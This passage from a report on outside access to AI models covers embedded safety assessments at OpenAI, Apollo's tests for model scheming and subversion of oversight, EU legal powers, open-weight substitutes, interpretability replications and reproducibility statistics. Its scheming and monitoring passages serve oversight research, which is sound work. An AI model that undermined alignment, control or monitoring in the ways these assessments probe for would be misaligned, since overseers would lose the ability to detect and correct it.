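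| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The models' internals, which it analyses with its own software |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks; a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests |

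In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times and an algorithm strengthens whatever scored well. METR can set its own priorities within the run. Its access to samples shows why the details of an agreement matter. Suppose METR reads 3,000 transcripts drawn at random and finds no misbehaviour. If the true rate of misbehaviour were $q$, the chance of that would be $(1-q)^{3000}$, which is about 5 per cent when $q$ is one in a thousand, so METR could be fairly confident that the rate was lower than that. But if the run produced ten million transcripts, nearly 10,000 could still contain misbehaviour. To find something that rare, an assessor needs to search the transcripts for it, and METR's agreement provides for searches and for experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour.

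Goodfire's role is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That may make the work more useful to OpenAI but less useful to a scientist who wants to know what is inside GPT-6.

### Six weeks under Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of what embedded assessors may do. Transluce's staff start work in early December and get six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, which ordinary customers never see, as well as the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can also run some of their own tests.

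OpenAI approves each member of the Transluce team beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks.

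Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say if the removals seriously affected its conclusions, but readers may not see all the evidence for those conclusions. Transluce also cannot publish any results on internal-only models.

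The second restriction is more serious for science. If the team found that OpenAI's tests for deception work well on released models but fail on the newest internal one, the public report could contain only the first half of that finding, which would mislead readers about the tests. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company would know about the failure, but other researchers would not.

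Clinical researchers have long dealt with sponsors like this. A drug company that pays for a trial often has the right to read the manuscript before the investigators submit it, and for years companies could quietly drop trials that went badly. Since 2005 the leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless its organisers registered it publicly before enrolling patients, so that others can at least see when a result is missing. Transluce's published list of requests and refusals similarly shows when access was refused, but it can't show when findings are missing about a model that Transluce isn't allowed to discuss.

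Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Critics soon compared the programme with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks conversations matter because employees can tell outsiders what they have missed. Anthropologists would face a similar problem if a chief chose whom they could interview, because they would learn mostly what the chief already knew.

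Under Apollo's agreement, if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI may also ask for confidential evidence to be cut from the two public reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

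Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. He called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI was now quietly retreating from it. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls short of the promise, but thinks it is worth having because nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit anyone and the assessors are credible.

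OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended, and said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while discussions were continuing. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports both statements and a memo in which Nightingale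 argued that the access was not enough to assess the claims Apollo had set out to test. Apollo had already said that the terms fell below its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Chen's word "initial" may matter, because the November announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages and described the access for the first. Both men could therefore be right about different parts of the agreement. But the announcement had promised selected models and checkpoints, in the plural, which is hard to reconcile with access to part of one model's training.

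The scope matters so much because Apollo wants to establish that certain things never happened, which nobody can confirm by looking in one place. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the ways people align and control it. The four claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that no model has attempted it in internal use, and that someone would detect the reasoning behind it. The first and third are claims that something never happened.

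Some invented numbers show how little a narrow assessment could add. Let $p$ be the probability, before the assessment, that some part of a model's training rewarded subversion, and let $d$ be the probability that the assessors would find this if it were true. If they find nothing, the probability that training did reward subversion becomes

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

The numerator is the chance that the problem exists and the assessors miss it, and the denominator is the total chance that they find nothing. Suppose $p$ is 30 per cent and the problem is equally likely to be in any of ten parts of training. An assessor who examines one part perfectly has a $d$ of 0.1, and a clean result lowers the probability of a problem from 30 to about 28 per cent. With access to everything and a $d$ of 0.9, a clean result would lower it to about 4 per cent. So if Meinke's description is accurate, a clean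 result from Apollo would be very weak evidence that the problem is absent. Finding a problem would still be informative, because a single clear case refutes a claim that something never happened.

### Anthropic's and Google's arrangements

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, for embedded evaluation of its models, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, which would let evaluators observe a model during training and speak directly to staff. It also says that many details are still undecided, and that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

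The doubts here are mostly about money. Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. Constantin describes the arrangement as Anthropic paying the firm that evaluates it, and adds that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic has acknowledged the problem, writing that the money should come from a shared fund or from governments, but that neither source exists yet. Transluce avoided this conflict of interest by working unpaid for six weeks, but an organisation funded by donations can't keep a large team inside several companies for years.

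Google has tried a different approach. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) described tests inside a cryptographically secured environment. Google calls them double-blind because the evaluator can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the evaluator's questions. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks*).

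This keeps a test from leaking into a later model's training data, and it lets the two sides cooperate without trusting each other much. It would be useful to a psychologist with a carefully built set of unpublished questions. But it is only a safer way to run a benchmark, so it wouldn't help someone who wants to patch activations or follow a model through training.

### Repeating work that nobody else may do

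When a laboratory reports a surprising result in C57BL/6J mice, another can order the same strain and repeat the experiment. Nobody can repeat an embedded assessment this way. To reproduce Transluce's study, a second team would need access to the same models, internal tests and transcripts, and OpenAI would have to approve every member. OpenAI might replace the models before it approved the team.

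METR intends to repeat its risk report periodically, on whatever models the companies then have. These repeats would show how the findings change over time, but not whether a different team, with other habits and blind spots, would have drawn the same conclusions in March 2026.

Physicists have faced a similar problem, because there is only one Large Hadron Collider. Its two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, have separate teams, and each team found the Higgs boson in 2012 without relying on the other's data. An AI company could do something like this by giving two assessors the same checkpoints and the same question. OpenAI's four assessors mostly have different questions, which lets them study more topics but means that few of their findings will overlap. Using two teams for one question would also double the security risk and the demands on staff time.

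An easier option is to let a second team check the first team's work without redoing the experiments. Economists in France who use confidential government data can have a certification agency called cascad rerun their code on the protected data and confirm that it produces the published results. For a similar check, an AI company would have to keep the models, prompts and transcripts from each assessment and give access to someone the assessor chooses. This would catch mistakes in the analysis, but not a poor choice of experiments.

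Replication may be the wrong standard for some of this work. When a firm audits a company's accounts, no second firm repeats the audit. Investors rely instead on the auditor's independence and professional rules, and in the United States a public board inspects a sample of auditors' files. One competent, well-inspected audit might be enough to establish whether OpenAI's monitoring worked in December 2026. A general claim about how training produces deception needs more evidence, because the next company's model may be different.

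Embedded assessors are only beginning to develop such professional rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for their work, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions inside OpenAI. AEF-1 resembles the ARRIVE guidelines for animal research, a checklist researchers use to report details such as the strain, sex and housing of their animals. Readers of an assessment need to know who paid, who chose the staff, which requests the company refused and what it removed from the report. They can then judge how far to trust a clean result and compare different companies' terms, which might embarrass the stricter companies. Because evaluators write the standard themselves, it can't oblige a company to give them access.

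### What the law can compel

In the European Union, the European Commission can now require companies to give it access to their models for evaluation. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, including by simulating attacks, but developers may do that testing themselves. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough to show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can require access to the model through an API or other technical means, and access to source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

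These are stronger powers than any embedded assessor has. Commission experts don't need the company's approval, and a developer that dislikes their questions can't limit them to part of one model's training. But the Act has a gap where Transluce's agreement is also weakest. It generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's power over a model that a company uses only internally is doubtful.

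The legislators gave the Commission these powers to enforce the law, not to support scientific research. When the Commission evaluates a model, it has to keep trade secrets confidential, so an academic serving as one of its experts might learn a good deal but could not necessarily publish it.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to what researchers want. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give non-public data to researchers whom a national regulator has vetted, if their project concerns certain risks to society. A platform can object that a request would expose its trade secrets or weaken its security, but the regulator decides. A psychologist can therefore use the law to get data from a social network about how its recommendations affect teenagers, but has no right under the AI Act to Claude's log-probabilities.

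## Open-weight models as substitute subjects

Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can read all of its log-probabilities without Moonshot's permission. Many researchers therefore experiment on an open-weight model instead of Claude or GPT-6 and hope that the results also hold for the closed models, much as neuroscientists record from rats to learn about people.

### What a download solves

Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can. A downloaded copy stays the same until its owner changes it, so a researcher can run the nurse prompts in March and the control prompts in June on the same network. No hidden system prompt, filter or router affects the replies, and a single run of the network gives the probabilities of both *leaves* and *water*. The researcher also doesn't need an account that a provider could suspend partway through the study.

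Developers sometimes update or withdraw a model's files, so Michaelov and colleagues recommend that researchers record when and where they downloaded the model and keep a copy. They also want researchers to report their hardware and software.

A researcher can't tell from the weights where a behaviour came from. If a downloaded model gives doses more readily to nurses, it might have learned this from nursing forums in its pretraining text, or later from the people who judged its replies. To find out, a researcher needs the training data, and ideally the training code and checkpoints too. Only a few families of models come with all of these, including EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM. With such a model, a researcher can check whether a planned test appears in the training text instead of guessing. But fully open models are comparatively small.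 The largest Pythia model has 12 billion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 250 times as many.

### How far behind the substitutes are

Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind on 3 December 2026, meaning that a closed model had first reached its score about three months earlier. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines several tests. Kimi scored 337 points and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights were released, but the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. At their own releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Amazon Ergo was 175.

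Some other measures show a longer lag. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. An undated forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Perhaps the open models had trained on the public questions, or their developers had tuned them for those benchmarks. Either way, open models will probably do somewhat worse on a researcher's new questions than their public scores suggest.

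None of these figures measures how similar two models are internally. Two models with the same total score may have got different questions right, or used different methods to answer the same ones.

Most interpretability research also uses much weaker models than the best available. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. More capable open models existed by then, but they are much harder to run.

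### The memory a large model needs

A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 GB. A high-end graphics processor might have 80 GB of memory, so a researcher needs thirteen of them just to hold the weights, before storing any activations.

| Model | Weights | Memory at one byte per weight | 80 GB processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 2.6 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 GB | 6 |
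| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 1,100 GB | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 35 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 trillion | 3,000 GB | 38 |

The figure for Kimi K3 comes from Shen (2026), *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. The memory figures double at two bytes per weight, which is common in research. A mixture-of-experts model must have all its experts in memory, because any token may be routed to any of them. Quantising a model to half a byte per weight would halve its memory figure, but would also slightly change the model being studied.

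Recorded activations also take up storage space. For a 60-layer network, saving 8,000 two-byte activations per layer takes about 1 MB per token, or about a terabyte for a thousand prompts of a thousand tokens each.

A server typically holds eight processors, too few for a trillion-weight model, which has to run across at least two servers. The researcher's software has to split the network between them while still giving access to any layer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider models of up to 70 billion weights manageable for a laboratory with good processors, and describe anything larger as much harder.

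### Borrowing a model that is already running

The US National Science Foundation funds a shared facility for this problem, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). Northeastern University developed it, and it runs on computers at the University of Illinois. Researchers use it through a free program called NNsight. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe what happens to an experiment:

1. The researcher writes a short program on a laptop. It names a model, a prompt and a change to make inside the network. In one example, the model is Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt is *The truth is the*, and the program sets three neurons in layer 16 to a value of 10 at the last word.
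2. NNsight turns the program into an intervention graph, which lists the researcher's operations and the points in the network where they read or replace values. It sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. The weights never leave the facility.
3. NDIF passes the file to processors that already hold the model. If the model is spread over several, each gets the whole file but handles only its own slice of the weights. They run the network and carry out the researcher's operations at the marked points.
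4. The laptop downloads the values that the researcher marked for saving. In the example this is the model's output, which changes to something like *lie*.

The server can also run the researcher's own calculations. For the Eiffel Tower experiment, it could subtract the logit of *Rome* from the logit of *Paris* and return one number instead of gigabytes of activations. Several people can use the same loaded model at once, so nobody has to wait an hour for weights to load before running a one-second test.

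NDIF's computers are free for researchers and students who have a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one, according to its page *The Fabric*. *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, also from NDIF, shows the language models Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20B and the older GPT-J. Users can have other models, including checkpoints, loaded on demand. NDIF's instructions for new users also mention DeepSeek-R1 models. The newest of the named models, gpt-oss-20B, came out in August 2025.

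The hardware may be one reason why the list is old. A copy of NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* on another website lists one machine with eight H200 processors and six machines with four smaller A40s each. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the large machine has 1,128 GB. Amazon Ergo would barely fit at one byte per weight, leaving hardly any memory for activations, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would not fit even at half a byte per weight.

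The European version, eDIF, is smaller. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-week trial at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Researchers send experiments through NNsight in the same way, and the server queues them. The server had eight processors with 48 GB each and mainly offered three models: GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama, with 8 and 70 billion weights, that DeepSeek had trained further on the replies of its R1 model. A researcher who studies the larger Llama model to learn about R1 is therefore already using a substitute for R1.

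Sixteen of the 29 applicants took part. They most often used activation patching and the logit lens, a way of reading a model's provisional next word from its middle layers. Downloading activations sometimes took half an hour, and models occasionally froze. About half of the few users who gave feedback thought eDIF had saved them 10 to 30 per cent of their time. The university has kept the server running for selected pilot users.

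### From rats to people, and from Kimi to Claude

After an experiment works on a substitute, the researcher still has to argue that the result applies to the target. Trott describes how neuroscientists face the same question with rats, whose brains they study because they may not open a person's. Rats and people inherited much from a common ancestor, including a cortex and a visual system. If mice, cats and monkeys all process edges in a picture in much the same way, people very probably do too, since otherwise our lineage would have had to lose the mechanism.

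A closer relative isn't always a better substitute. Rats cannot vomit, so researchers who test anti-nausea drugs often use ferrets, even though ferrets are more distantly related to us than rats are. Rats are also unsuitable for studying the questions that interest Trott most, such as how children learn words, because they have nothing known to resemble human language.

As far as outsiders know, Claude and Kimi have no common ancestor in this sense, because each company trained its model from its own random weights. The models have similar tasks, and probably similar architectures and a lot of the same training text. Biologists would call any resulting resemblance convergence. Octopuses and people both have eyes with a lens and a retina, though their common ancestor had nothing so elaborate. But the nerve fibres leave an octopus's retina from behind and a human's from in front, which is why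 people have a blind spot and octopuses don't. Convergence can produce the same overall design with different wiring, and interpretability researchers study the wiring.

Some models are built from others. The models on eDIF started with Llama's weights and were trained on R1's replies. A researcher could likewise train an open model on Claude's replies, if Anthropic's terms allowed it, and get a model that behaves more like Claude, but its internals would still derive from the open model.

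A finding that holds in several unrelated open models is more likely to hold in a closed one, and it can yield a prediction that outsiders can test with text alone. Suppose that in Kimi, Llama and OLMo, a user's claim to be a nurse works mainly by activating a representation of hospitals. Claude should then give dosing information less often to a nurse writing from home about a sick relative than to a nurse on a ward. If it doesn't, the explanation is probably wrong for Claude, but if it does, other explanations remain possible. Drug developers can go on to test a drug on people, but outsiders have no equivalent test for Claude because they can't examine its internal representations.

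Companies publish some of what they find inside their own models, so outsiders can look for the same things in open models.

### Rhymes planned in advance

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line *He saw a carrot and had to grab it*, the model continued *His hunger was like a starving rabbit*. The team traced this planning with a transcoder, a network that breaks activations into millions of features, most of which each respond to one concept. Features for *rabbit* and *habit* were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the team suppressed these features and injected another word's feature there, the ending changed. Injecting it at other positions had no effect. In a test on 25 poems, the line ended in the injected word 70 per cent of the time, although the team had found planned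 words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Outside researchers have mostly failed to find this kind of planning in small open models. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B with the same first line. The model completed the couplet with *A tasty treat, a crunchy habit*, but showed no sign of having chosen *habit* in advance.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights, starting with an easier kind of planning. To complete *Someone who handles financial records is*, a model has to anticipate *accountant* to write *an* rather than *a*. The two smallest models always wrote *a*. The largest got more than 80 per cent of the *an* cases right, and switching off its features for the upcoming noun reduced its accuracy on those cases.

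Couplets were harder for the models. Hanna and Ameisen define planning as both settling on a word early and writing towards it. When they altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time, while the best model normally rhymed 60 per cent of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original ones had, so the models were keeping track of the sound they needed without preparing for a particular word. Ameisen works at Anthropic and helped develop its circuit tracing, so the test was not fully independent, though it gave the original result little support.

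In the most thorough attempt, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) used a single consumer graphics card to test four open models with up to 2.6 billion weights, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. Injecting a rhyme word worked at only one position, as in Claude, but that position was next to the rhyme instead of at the line break. Even there, the injection made the word likely enough to change the text in only two of the seven combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

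Jacopin then injected the word at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In one Gemma experiment, the injected word was the first word of 703 out of 720 lines, and the rhyme was unaffected. A typical line was *Around the beach he soon found out*, where "Around" was the injected word.

The transcoders might have missed the plan, so Jacopin also used activation patching, which doesn't need transcoders. Jacopin took two poems identical up to the last word of the third line and copied everything the network had computed at the line break from one to the other. The rhyme changed to the other poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines with the patch, compared with 4 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test could have detected a rate as low as 1.4 per cent.

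Jacopin says this limits where the result applies but does not refute it, which seems right. These models are tiny, and one, Llama 3.2 1B, rhymed so rarely in the format the patching test needed that Jacopin had to leave it out. Jacopin also searched for features differently. Anthropic worked backwards from a particular completion, while Jacopin looked for features that promote rhyming words, which may not be the ones that hold a plan. Small choices changed the results greatly. In one model, replacing a single injected feature raised the effect from 3.5 times the baseline probability to 33,860 times, so a test of only the first feature would have found almost no effect.

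Other findings from Anthropic's circuit tracing have transferred better to open-weight models. Hanna and Ameisen mention earlier work on multi-hop reasoning, in which a model combines two facts, such as that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The circuits for this in Gemma-2 2B look similar to those in Claude.

### Injected thoughts

Lindsey later tested whether a model can notice a change to its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he steered Claude models towards a concept and asked whether they detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that they succeeded about 20 per cent of the time and almost never claimed to detect a thought when he had injected nothing.

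*Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced this result in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The team injected the concept only while the model processed the first message, then asked about the injection afterwards. Because they had the weights, they could also follow the signal through the network, which outsiders could not have done from Claude's text. The signal was strong in the middle layers and weaker in the last ones, so counting the model's replies probably underestimates how much it detects.

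Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on a Qwen and a Llama model with 821 concepts. Both models often detected an injection. Neither raised a false alarm, in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, but with so few controls, a true false-alarm rate of 5 per cent could easily have gone undetected. The models seemed to detect that something was odd without being able to identify it, as they frequently named the wrong concept, often *apple*.

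*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model might detect and report irregularities in its processing without representing its own states, in which case calling this "introspection" would overstate it. The paper also sets aside a result by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned a Qwen model until it detected 95.5 per cent of injections, because the training may have installed a new ability instead of revealing an existing one.

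Here researchers used open-weight models to confirm a company's result, and its critics used them to run experiments. Several teams have found the detection, so the dispute is now about what it means.

### Behaviour that only the strongest models have

The main objection to substitutes is that the most important behaviour may appear only in the most capable models. Planning in Qwen-3 supports this objection, because researchers who stopped at 1.7 billion weights would have concluded that these models cannot choose between *a* and *an*. The objection is even harder to answer for models that companies use only internally, because there are no public scores to show how far ahead they are.

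A company's own training may matter as much as capability. In Lindsey's experiments, models with only pretraining raised so many false alarms that they showed no net ability to detect injections. Some Claude variants whose later training was meant to make them refuse less also raised many. *Latent Introspection* cites an experiment in which removing the directions associated with refusal from a model's activations raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The way a developer trains a model to talk can evidently nearly hide an ability the model has. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects closed companies to pull further ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which would also make their models less like the open-weight substitutes.

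Michaelov and colleagues argue that nobody should choose a closed model just because of its reported performance, since outsiders can't compare it fairly with an open one. This is a good argument when the differences on a benchmark are small, but a weak one for researchers who want to study an ability that no open model has shown. Michaelov and colleagues themselves accept that one success is enough to prove that a closed model has an ability.

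Open-weight models trail closed ones by three months, so an ability exclusive to closed models today may soon appear in one that researchers can download. Interpretability research has a longer wait. Hanna and Ameisen point out that hardly anyone has published transcoders for large models, and that open studies of circuits in models with more than 8 billion weights are still rare.

Some tests don't need a transcoder, however. Jacopin's patching experiment requires only a model that rhymes well and access to its activations, so a researcher could run it on Llama 3.1 405B through NDIF. If copying the activations at the line break changed the rhyme there, the failures in small models would seem to be due to their size. If it didn't, Anthropic's result would begin to look specific to Claude or to Anthropic's methods.

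## How often published studies can be repeated, and what they can show

Jacopin could try Anthropic's rhyming experiment only on other models. A study that just sends prompts to a commercial model should be easier to repeat, since anyone who pays can send the same prompts. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this holds in software engineering research, where the experiments consist largely of code.

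### Sixty-nine papers and five reruns

The team searched the 2024 proceedings of ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, and found 78 papers with language-model experiments. They added seven from ASE, a conference on automated software engineering, choosing only papers whose materials had a quality badge from the computing society ACM. Of the 85 papers, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, and the team could get only five of the 18 to run.

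They repeated all or part of each of the five studies up to 30 times, spending no more than $500 on each and not asking the original researchers for help. This gave them a range of values for each published figure, and they judged a figure likely to be reproducible if it fell within the middle 95 per cent of that range.

| Task for the model | Published figures inside the range |
|---|---|
| Translating programs into other programming languages | Neither of two: 79.9 and 85.5 per cent success published, at most 56 per cent in any rerun |
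| Summarising code | None |
| Writing regular expressions (search patterns for text) | 5 of 26 |
| Finding security flaws in C and C++ code | About two thirds |
| Turning software logs into structured records | 25 of 32 |

Angermeir and colleagues fully reproduced none of the five. They classed the last two as partly reproduced and the first three as not reproduced.

Full reproduction is a strict standard for a study with many figures. If all 32 figures in the log study were sound, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of falling inside its range, the chance that all 32 would do so is 0.95³², or about 19 per cent. The seven misses are more than chance would normally produce, but they were small. For example, one published score was 0.881, and the range was 0.896 to 0.902. Five studies is also a small sample. Even if 40 per cent of such studies were fully reproducible, a sample of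 five would contain none about 8 per cent of the time.

Some published results were too easy to reproduce because repeated runs varied so widely. In the security study, precision (the share of flagged code that really had a flaw) ranged from 50 to 82 per cent for one version of the prompt over 30 runs of the same program, so a published value of 75.2 per cent was very likely to count as reproduced. The original researchers had run their experiments only twice.

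The failures in the first three studies are harder to explain away. The code-summary study tested a way of adding information to prompts that was supposed to beat a simpler method. In the reruns it still did slightly better for Java but worse for Python and PHP, so the practical advice reversed for two of the three languages. For the regular expressions, the team reports that at least the trends held, such as better results with ten attempts than with one. That example is weak evidence that the findings can be repeated, because ten attempts include the first and can't do worse than it.

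### What went wrong

The team listed the obstacles they met in the 18 papers that had looked complete. Some papers had several.

| Obstacle | Papers |
|---|---|
| Missing files | 6 |
| Unspecified or conflicting versions of supporting software | 6 |
| Faulty code | 5 |
| Retired model | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Materials that could not run at all | 2 |
| No handling of errors during long runs | 2 |
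| Outdated connection to an external service | 1 |

Retired models are the only one of these problems specific to closed models. Three of the thirteen studies that never ran depended on a retired model. Two of those three also had faulty code, and the third also used the outdated external service. Most of the thirteen would have failed with an open-weight model too.

Closed models may have been a bigger problem for the studies that did run. Most of the code-summary study used a Codex model that OpenAI later withdrew, so the team could repeat only a smaller part. The translation researchers named their model only as GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues used the June 2023 snapshot, which may have been the wrong one. They also had to install the programming languages themselves. The fall of about 30 percentage points could come from a different snapshot, a change in OpenAI's service or the new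 installation, and nobody can now tell which. OpenAI shut down the June snapshot in October 2026, so nobody can check the rerun either.

Poor reporting makes it even harder to repeat studies of retired models. Of all 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data and another 15 provided too little to use. Eight identified the model only by a general name, such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM", and 29 gave the temperature. If a paper doesn't name the version of an open-weight model, a reader can download the likely versions and check which one gives the published results. Readers can't do this with a closed model once the company has retired those versions.

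Medical researchers often leave out the same details. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* examined 246 radiology papers. All of them named the model, but only 27.6 per cent gave the exact version, so a reader trying to repeat any of the others would have to guess it. Only 35.8 per cent gave the date of access. Full prompts were available for 41.1 per cent, and 26 per cent gave no prompts. The audit checked what the papers reported and did not rerun the studies, so it doesn't show how many results would hold.

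Some psychologists have been unable to reproduce their own results with language models. In Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, one group of contributors reports that they could no longer reproduce their initial results when revising a paper. They say changes by the provider are the likely cause. They also cite Yax and colleagues, who could not replicate their results with ChatGPT and GPT-4 after three months.

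### Rerunning an analysis and repeating an experiment

Research on people also has problems with replication. The best-known evidence comes from the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists who repeated 100 published studies with new volunteers. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reports that 97 per cent of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36 per cent of the repeats did. The effects in the repeats were on average half as large.

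A later project, SCORE, covered the social and behavioural sciences more widely. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They tested claims from 164 papers on new data, and *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that about 49 per cent replicated. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the typical effect accounted for about 6 per cent of the differences between people in the original studies and 1 per cent in the repeats.

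SCORE also tested whether someone else doing the same analysis on the original data would get the published result. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) found that data had been made available for only 24 per cent of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers the team could test, 54 per cent were precisely reproducible and 74 per cent were at least approximately reproducible.

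More recent papers do not look much better. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that reran the analyses in 64 articles published by a leading psychology journal in 2024 and 2025. Of the attempts that started from the final, cleaned data, 58 per cent fully succeeded, compared with 28 per cent of those that started from the raw data. The rate was lower for raw data mostly because the original researchers had not shared how they turned it into the final data.

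| Project | What the team repeated | Where the data came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angermeir and colleagues | The original code | New replies, often from another version of the model | 0 of 5 fully, 2 partly |
| Brodeur and colleagues | The analysis | The original volunteers' stored answers | 58% fully from final data |
| Miske and colleagues | The analysis | The original data | 54% precisely |
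| *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* | The whole experiment | New volunteers | 36% significant |
| *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* | The test of the claim | New volunteers, or records not used before | 49% of papers |

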